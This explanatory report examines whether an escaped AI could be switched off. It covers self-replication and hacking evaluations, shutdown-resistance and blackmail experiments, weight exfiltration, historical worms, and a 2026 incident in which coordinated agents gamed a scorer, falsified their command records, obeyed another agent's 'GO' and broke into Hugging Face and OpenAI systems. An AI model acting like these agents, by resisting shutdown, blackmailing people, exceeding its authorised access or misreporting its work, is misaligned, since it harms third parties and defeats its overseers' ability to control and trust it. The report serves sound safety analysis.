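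The internet has no single off switch, because it is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks that send traffic around any gap. Cutting undersea cables would separate continents but leave the networks inside each one working. Even a complete shutdown would only isolate the copies, which could keep running wherever they were and reconnect when the internet came back. Meanwhile, people would have lost the payment systems, supply chains and communications they needed to find the copies.

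An AI built to hunt the rogue AI, or to take up the computing power the rogue AI needs, would do less damage if it worked. But it would have to enter millions of computers without their owners' permission and resist the rogue AI's attempts to remove it. Whoever released it would also be relying on it to stay under control when somebody else's AI had just escaped control.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises Vermeer's findings as bleak, with no reliable option among the three. That is a strong argument for acting early, while an AI is still in a few data centres, but it doesn't show that a widespread AI would be impossible to remove. Defenders could clean machines country by country, monitor chip sales and fix the weaknesses the AI depended on. These measures might well be enough against a slow worm on television boxes, but they would be too slow against a superintelligence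 on the verge of winning.

RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that one of the main needs was to establish who or what was responsible. A government that mistook a rogue AI's attack for a foreign state's might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

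### What makes a system hard to unplug

Staff at Britain's Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He listed six properties that make any system hard to switch off, whether or not it involves a computer. The system may gain power too quickly for anyone to react, hide its power or aims, or have no single part whose loss would stop it. People may depend on it. It may be able to defend itself, and it may be able to copy itself or grow. Any one of these properties, if strong enough, can make a system hard to switch off.

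Developers already have reasons to build in some of the features that make an AI hard to unplug. Customers want a service that is fast, keeps running when one data centre fails, and is useful enough to organise their work around. An AI that wanted to stay on would also have reasons to hide, defend and copy itself. Sourbut expected the earliest resistance to unplugging to come from people, including those who had become attached to an AI as a friend or partner.

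The television-box worm and Agent-5 from *AI 2027* would be hard to remove for different reasons. The worm would be spread over millions of devices, though hardly anyone would object to its removal. Agent-5 runs in a few data centres at known addresses, and a government could cut their cables in an afternoon. But by that point in the story, the company, the armed forces and much of the economy rely on Agent-5's work, and the officials who would have to order this have been taking its advice.

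## Experiments on self-copying, shutdown and hacking

To measure an AI agent's ability to copy itself, researchers put it on a closed network, tell it to make a copy on another computer, and count how often it succeeds. To measure its tendency to copy itself or resist shutdown, they give it a different task and a reason to do either, then watch what it does. An escape that nobody ordered would require both the ability and the tendency, and a high score on one is poor evidence about the other.

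### Parts of the job

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures models' ability to copy themselves with a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. They cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and keeping access to the machine it runs on. In one task, the model has to pass the identity checks that financial companies make on new customers, and in another it has to buy time on a cloud computer.

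According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models were best at getting money and computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. AISI thought they would probably fail in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anybody noticing. It had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

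A model with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete an escape about 13 per cent of the time.

Success rates also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 RepliBench task groups when one success in ten tries was enough. A model with a 7 per cent chance of success per try has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That would be good enough for opening accounts with cloud companies, since a rejected customer can go elsewhere, but much less useful against a server that locks down after the first suspicious login.

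### The whole job, on easy targets

The nonprofit Palisade Research tested hacking and self-copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In each run, it gave an agent a single prompt to break into a particular computer, which hosted a badly secured website, and set up a working AI model there. A run succeeded if the new copy responded to requests.

Some models often refused, so their success rates depend on whether refusals count as failures:

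| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
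| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The middle column better shows what the models can do. Rewording the prompt overcame many of the refusals, and anyone can download a Qwen model, whose weights are public, and train it to stop refusing. The last column is closer to what happens when somebody simply asks. Neither column shows how likely a model is to do this without being asked.

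GPT-5 failed the whole task every time, although by that summer two leading models were passing more than 60 per cent of AISI's tests of separate parts. The two evaluations used different tasks, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model that can do each part can also do the whole task.

The later models found it easier to break into a machine than to get a copy running on it. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs it didn't refuse, but only six ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and got 29 copies working. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from getting better at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine, which is ordinary technical work that customers pay for. A company couldn't easily prevent its model from learning to do this without making it less useful for other technical work.

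Palisade gave the Claude and GPT models the weights of a Qwen model to install, because their own weights were out of reach on their developers' servers. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up another developer's AI on a hacked computer, not how well it can copy itself. The Qwen models did copy their own weights.

Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Its researchers started the 27-billion-weight Qwen model on a computer in Canada and set up three vulnerable computers in the United States, Finland and India. The model broke into the first of these, copied itself there and passed on the original prompt. That copy did the same to the next computer, and so on. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, until the researchers stopped it.

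A success rate of one in three would hardly slow such a model down. Palisade found that each copy took between 30 and 60 minutes. Even if every copy needed three one-hour tries to make another, the population could double about every three hours and in under five days exceed the 20 billion or so devices now online, though the model would run out of suitable computers long before that. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers with the right chips that an agent can reach and break into.

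In the tests, the prompt gave the agent the target's address. Each website had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and kept login details for the whole computer in a place where real websites rarely keep them. The experiment is strong evidence about copying after a break-in, but these conditions make it weak evidence about how many real computers an agent could break into.

A frontier model acting on its own would also need access to its own weights and enough hardware, but Palisade's researchers expect both barriers to weaken. A model might instead train a smaller one to imitate it, or send out a different model in its place, as Opus 4.6 in effect did when told to. But an AI that wanted its goals to survive would have to be confident that the substitute shared them.

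As AI models got better at replicating themselves in tests, Anthropic and OpenAI gave this ability less formal attention. Palisade notes that Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards, but had dropped it from the relevant thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

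### Copies nobody asked for

Researchers told the models to spread in the Palisade tests and in Anthropic's later test with simulated Android devices. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested what models would do without such an order. Each of 21 models had to run an online service on a cluster, a group of computers managed by shared software. In one setting, the service became overloaded. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service to save resources, and the instructions described the model as one of those instances. Each model had ten trials per setting.

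Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Context made a great difference. Claude Sonnet 4 never started more instances than it needed when the service was overloaded, but it did in nine of ten trials when the cluster was shutting instances down. Its risk score, which combines how often a model makes new instances with how far it exceeds the number needed, rose from 0.05 to 0.95.

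These numbers are less alarming than they sound. "Replication" here meant starting more instances of a service, which is a routine engineering task. The weights of the commercial models were never on the cluster, so those models couldn't have copied their own weights. The prompt in the second setting also gave the model the primary mission of keeping the service continuously available and required it to take appropriate measures if instances disappeared. A human administrator with those orders might well start extra instances too. Zhang and colleagues call it an escape when a model sets up a separate group of instances that the shutdowns can't reach, but they also score it as completing the task.

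A follow-up came closer to testing for self-preservation. Zhang and colleagues told four models that they weren't allowed to use any of the cluster's resources, then repeated the test with a warning that any model that failed would be shut down and replaced.

| Trials out of ten in which the model started new instances | No rule | Rule against using resources | Rule plus shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|---|
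| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32b, not reasoning first | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues see a "concerning tendency" in o4-mini to disregard rules when its survival is at stake. It started surplus instances in two trials under threat and in none without it, but the rest of the difference is one trial in ten, which could easily be chance. The threat made no difference to how often the other three models started new instances. More worryingly, Zhang and colleagues' figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the rule every time, with or without a threat, although they write in their discussion that the Claude models obeyed it perfectly. This looks like a model putting its assigned job before a restriction, which doesn't require any fear of being switched off.

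*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a scenario with persistent termination threats. It defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision, a much stricter standard than starting another instance of a service. The two papers come from the same laboratory in Shanghai and share several authors, so they are best treated as one research programme rather than as independent confirmation.

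### Threats of shutdown and replacement

Palisade had tested resistance to shutdown more directly in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models easy arithmetic problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. A model could allow the shutdown or tamper with it and continue working. OpenAI's o3 tampered with it in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt had no instructions on how to respond, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt included an instruction to allow itself to be shut down.

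Their paper, *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, extended the test to newer models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes interfered with shutdown, even when explicitly told not to. The highest rate for any combination of model and wording was 97 per cent. Models resisted more when the prompt suggested that they would never run again. They also resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, even though models should treat these as especially important.

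Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, since the prompt told them both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly that accepting shutdown took priority over the task, and the models stopped resisting.

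This is strong evidence against a fixed desire to stay on, at least in those two models. An agent that cared only about finishing problems, or about surviving, would have had no reason to behave differently when the instruction was clearer. But Palisade's later results show that clear wording doesn't reliably stop every model from resisting shutdown. Relying on wording for safety is also worrying because developers can't foresee every case in which a shutdown will conflict with a task.

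Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known version, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Although nobody suggested it, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate but didn't bring it to zero.

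Lynch and colleagues had deliberately closed off gentler options, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote, before acting, that the situation was real, against 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, in which case tests would make models look safer than they are. But the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, so some other difference between the runs, such as how carefully it was reasoning, might explain both why it suspected a test and why it resorted to blackmail less often.

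*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises two other groups' tests of whether models facing replacement or retraining try to escape by copying their weights elsewhere. In 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, then staged an easy opportunity for it to copy its weights out. It took the opportunity in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the setup, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

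The model's motive in Greenblatt's experiment was awkward for safety researchers, because it was resisting training that would have made it more harmful. To correct their mistakes, developers need a model to accept retraining even when it disapproves, since otherwise they have to hope that it resists only the changes it should.

Newer models do better on some of these tests, but developers have become less sure what a good result means. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported much less misbehaviour such as blackmail than in earlier models. It also reported that the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and that suppressing this suspicion inside the model brought back some of the bad behaviour.

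### The chimpanzee comparison

In the 1970s, several research groups believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the projects, then reviewed film of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that much of Nim's signing was a response to prompting from his teachers. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argue that research on scheming AI risks making the same mistake. They say it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models as having wants and intentions without a clear theory of what these would be in a machine. They call for better experiments, but don't conclude that the danger is imaginary.

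The blackmail test supports the complaint. A language model learns from a lot of fiction, in which a secret affair mentioned early usually matters later. Given emails about a threatened AI and an executive's affair, the model may simply be continuing the story. The shutdown threat in the cluster experiment has a different problem, which Summerfield and colleagues' advice would have helped with. There, a striking claim about survival rested largely on one or two trials.

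Defenders of the experiments can argue that a model's reason for sending a blackmail email hardly matters if the email is real. An AI playing a villain, like Gwern's Clippy, does as much damage as one that means it. They can also point to the controls in some of the studies. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in only 0.5 per cent of Greenblatt's control trials, so the information about retraining caused most of the attempts, whatever was going on inside the model.

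But the motive matters for predicting what happens next. A model acting out a story might stop when its surroundings become dull, while a model pursuing a goal would keep going. Most of a real takeover would be dull, with months of paying invoices and renewing server contracts. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that models can do harmful things in the middle of a task than that they have plans of their own.

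### A network with no planted way in

Every escape in the published stories would involve breaking into well-defended computers, and test results in this area have changed very quickly. AISI has AI models attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. It describes one of the earlier ranges, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack across about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The range had a planted attack route and no defenders, and the model started with access to the network.

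Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI reports that a later version finished it in six out of ten attempts and finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three out of ten attempts.

Models that anyone can download are some way behind the leading American models. On a simulated network with a planted route, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The later steps are harder, so the gap in ability is wider than the gap in steps. Kimi K3's progress still matters to the escape scenario because its weights are free to download, so nobody has to steal them.

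AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models did this without human help in every completed run.

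Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but if the true success rate were below 78 per cent, twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

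How the models succeeded may be more important than how often. In February, Liu and colleagues found that agents in hacking exercises tended either to succeed on the first try or to fail, because they rarely worked out what had gone wrong and changed their approach. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, combined what they had learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges. An escaped AI would need this persistence, since nobody would have designed the obstacles it faced to be solvable.

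Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions of the test, most of which helped the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no security staff and no AI responding to alarms.
- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the computers that faced the outside.
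- One of the usual Windows protections was off, for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines.

The last of these could make an intrusion harder, because a real network is bigger and more confusing, or easier, because many intruders get in through old machines and careless users. Zorz also reports that AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could improve the models' results.

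The lack of defenders is the test condition that matters most for the doom scenario. Palisade cites a 2024 industry report in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have finished in under a day, so defenders might not have made much difference at an average company. They would probably matter a great deal at an AI company where people and other AIs watched the server holding its weights. No published result here shows a model getting through that kind of defence.

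Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a less complete advance. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, all of which used real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Oddly, both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are an imperfect guide to what will stop an AI.

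AISI gave the models their goal in Zero Energy, so the result is evidence only of ability. In September, AISI had used simulations to test what models tend to do. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. However, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

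Both findings could be correct, because a model might overstep less often in the wide range of work that OpenAI simulated and more often in the particular situations that AISI built. OpenAI has an interest in the favourable result, but AISI designs its tests to find misbehaviour, so AISI's rates don't estimate how often a model oversteps in ordinary use. Unusual situations matter more than the average when judging the risk of an escape.

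### Rare attempts and long campaigns

A test can miss rare behaviour. If a model never tries to copy itself in 3,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence (the usual rule of thumb is three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, a model handling a million jobs a day would try about a thousand times a day. Most attempts would presumably fail, and a company monitoring the model would learn about the problem quickly. AISI's finding of no spontaneous copying by late 2025 is therefore reassuring about those models' usual behaviour, but it can't rule out an occasional attempt. The finding also predates the models that solved Zero Energy.

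More runs wouldn't settle whether a model has a stable aim to escape. A stable aim should appear in different settings, survive changes of wording and lead the model to give up other things for it. The results so far mostly don't fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 was restrained in one cluster setting and excessive in the other, and o3's resistance to shutdown fell sharply after a change to the instructions. These results are hard to reconcile with a single hidden goal that explains everything the models do. But a model that had such a goal and knew about the tests could produce the same inconsistency by behaving well whenever it suspected one, so researchers would need some way of checking a model's goals other than watching its behaviour.

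Whether a model could survive after escaping is a separate gap in the evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It examines two 2025 studies, including the RepliBench paper, and finds that neither shows a model continuing to replicate by itself while acquiring resources, avoiding detection and adding computing power. Palisade's chain of four computers, a separate experiment, went further than either study, but it lasted less than three hours and ran on machines that Palisade had paid for and left unguarded.

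A proper test would run for weeks. The AI would have to earn enough money to rent its servers and replace the copies it lost, while skilled defenders tried to remove it. Running this test on the real internet could cause the escape it was meant to study, so someone would have to build a simulation large enough to include customers, cloud companies and police.

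## What has happened with worms, botnets and AI agents

People have released simple self-copying programs on the internet since the 1980s. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers running a common version of the Unix operating system. He seems to have meant it to spread quietly, but it often copied itself onto machines that already had it, and the extra copies made those machines too slow to use.

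The usual estimate is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of the worm's creator, Robert Morris, later wrote that somebody had guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10 per cent of them.

Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within about a day. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but it came back if the machine was still connected and still had the same flaws. Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but made it harder to get the fixes. Morris had asked another friend to post instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late. Most sites were working normally again within about a week.

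### Conficker

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, lasted much longer. A month earlier, Microsoft had fixed the weakness the worm used, so it spread among computers whose owners hadn't installed the update. By early 2009 it had reached between 9 and 15 million machines, including some in the French navy and Britain's Ministry of Defence.

Computers infected with Conficker checked 250 web addresses for instructions, and the list changed every day. Security companies and researchers formed a working group that registered the addresses before Conficker's makers could. The makers then released a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, and the group persuaded more than a hundred internet registries to help block those too. The makers put spam software and fake antivirus programs on some machines, but nobody ever used the whole botnet for a large attack.

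Cutting the botnet off from its makers didn't remove the worm from infected computers. In 2015, the researchers Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten reported that nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after defenders took over its addresses. They found that national campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

If Conficker fell from ten million machines to one million in six years, the number halved about every 22 months, and the average infection lasted more than two and a half years. In the earlier calculation, a worm that infected another device every four days would die out only if people cleaned each device in less than four days on average. People might have cleaned their computers faster if Conficker had still been dangerous, but probably not several hundred times faster.

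### The police uninstall Emotet

Criminals used the Emotet botnet to get into companies' networks and sold that access to other criminals. American officials said it had infected more than 1.6 million computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized Emotet's servers and redirected the infected computers to servers of their own. They then used the botnet's own update system to send out a program that, on 25 April, removed Emotet.

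This worked because the machines took orders from central servers, so whoever controlled the servers could order the machines to remove Emotet. But the police hadn't caught everyone who knew how to run it. Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the seizure, when another botnet began installing it.

### What carries over to an AI

The Morris worm and Conficker were each well under a megabyte and could run on ordinary computers of the day. A one-terabyte model is more than a million times bigger and needs several specialised chips, so far fewer machines could host it, and defenders would be more likely to notice the file as it moved. An AI that only directed a botnet wouldn't need to copy itself onto the infected machines, but police could disrupt it much as they disrupted Emotet if they found the computers it was running on.

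The old worms could do only what their programmers had written into them. When defenders blocked Conficker's addresses, people had to write a new version. An AI could look for a way round a block by itself and try different approaches on different machines. AI already helps people write worms. Sabin reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build one that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

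Conficker also suggests that an AI wouldn't need to be especially inventive to spread, since millions of people hadn't installed a free fix for a known weakness. The AI would need more ability to keep control of the infected machines once defenders knew about it.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of the agents' usual safeguards and intended them to work alone, without internet access.

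The fullest outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

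ExploitGym's creators did not plan to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a storage system that other agents could read. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

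Within hours the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. The automatic scorer in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it and stopped. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check, so they spent most of the next few days trying to defeat that check.

They organised themselves to do it, with one agent acting as coordinator and sending roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents recruited those with little computing budget left, persuading them to try experiments that might ruin their own results but would help the group learn about the scorer. Some agents also learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 per cent of the records, always in small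 tests, and the reasons the agents gave were about fooling the scorer, not people.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys that their owners had left exposed online. The group was looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours joined. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

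Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate answer.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused, writing that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. A few refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". One agent suggested politely emailing the owner of some data to ask for access, but raised an ethical concern about doing so, and another vetoed the plan.

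The attack slowed on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

### OpenAI's own computers

The agents had been doing similar things since the spring. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a note to other agents on 12 May, during training, and the first unintended internet access was on 26 May. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who handled a security problem in early July didn't know how important the messages were. They rebuilt the storage system for other reasons, which happened to erase the message board. Agents set up a new one the day the rebuilt system came into use.

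After losing access to Hugging Face, agents went further into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity. The agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines, the isolated computers in which agents are supposed to work. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* quotes OpenAI's account of five agents that built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The agents on the message board had been looking for roughly this kind of information about grading from the start.

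Later agents could also use the work of agents that had stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which another internal model used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access.

OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data, and it hasn't reported that any agent copied a model's weights. But no outsider has examined the events of 19 July as closely as the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues covered only events up to 13 July.

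That agreement also limited their investigation to seven questions and six days at OpenAI's offices, and it let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the main model involved. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader points out that this method would fail completely if the models were scheming together.

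The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages and found that their records covered well over 95 per cent of the message board's activity. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain, because it depends on what the agents wrote while reasoning and on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol selected for the investigators.

### A devoted collective, a training result or negligence

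In the essay that contained his 6-to-12-month forecast, Amodei wrote that the agents "essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective". He was referring to their attacks on unrelated targets and to the agents that sacrificed themselves for the group. The high rate of participation and the recruiters' success support his description.

But the agents were less united than his phrase suggests. They got in each other's way, and OpenAI quotes one complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause. Many of those that "sacrificed" themselves had already seen the flag and believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

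Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", and that they communicated because training had rewarded it. OpenAI's findings partly support this. The company trains models to work together on some tasks and thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of that training. During one training run, agents also increasingly tried to get round the limits of their test environments, and the training reinforced this behaviour.

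Misra's explanation doesn't show that the agents were aligned, because nobody at OpenAI meant to train them to attack Hugging Face, and the task instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, called the attack an example of negligence rather than of a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he had no obvious reason to criticize the company. OpenAI's admissions support him. The company had automatic monitors that read models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

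OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that customers were in much less danger than the July tests might imply. But a company running a hundred times as many agents could still have about as many incidents.

Misra's and Guerrero-Saade's views are compatible. The agents tried to cheat because of their training, and got so far because of poor security. Negligence doesn't make the doom scenario much less plausible, because most of the published stories also depend on someone being careless. But a more careful company might have stopped these agents with existing tools.

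### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

By October 2026, two of Sourbut's four types of rogue activity, breaking in and breaking out, had happened. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical.

Human criminals break into computers every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year but thinks the problem is largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and repairing weaknesses. AI agents that break into computers add to a problem that companies and police already know how to handle, though not very well.

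OpenAI's agents broke out before they reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still switch off the model. In a full escape, the developer would lose control of the model itself. Nobody has reported one. In insider infiltration, an AI would work against an organisation from a trusted position inside it. The agents with administrator access at OpenAI came close to having an insider's power, but they got it by breaking in. In *AI 2027*, people willingly give Agent-5 such power.

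Other companies' models have caused similar, less serious incidents. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August that agents had exceeded the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events, and another company's models for the rest. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* names Anthropic as the other company whose models took unauthorised actions online. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that a Claude agent used social engineering (tricking people into giving help or information) in one case.

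In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had also accessed outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and American governments, after failing to complete their tasks. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" lets companies avoid responsibility, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted these agents from accessing outside servers. That is a fair criticism of the company, but the lack of a specific prohibition would not excuse a person who broke into a government database.

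Willison (2026) notes on his blog that Google also confirmed that its model Gemini had hacked three companies. He quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who worries about how readily OpenAI's agents followed instructions left by other agents. Green says that if personal AI assistants passed on instructions through email or shared documents in the same way, they would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

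A worm like that would spread a short text instead of a terabyte of weights, and it wouldn't have to find new chips because every infected assistant would already be running on its provider's computers. The provider could therefore block the text or stop the assistants, which would be much easier than cleaning ten million home computers. Defenders might even be able to spread their own message telling the agents to stop, since agents that obey a stranger's "GO" might obey that too.

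### OpenAI's pause and its stop button

OpenAI paused some training and tightened its security after the July incident, but there was another breach, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper acknowledges that it would be difficult to make these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

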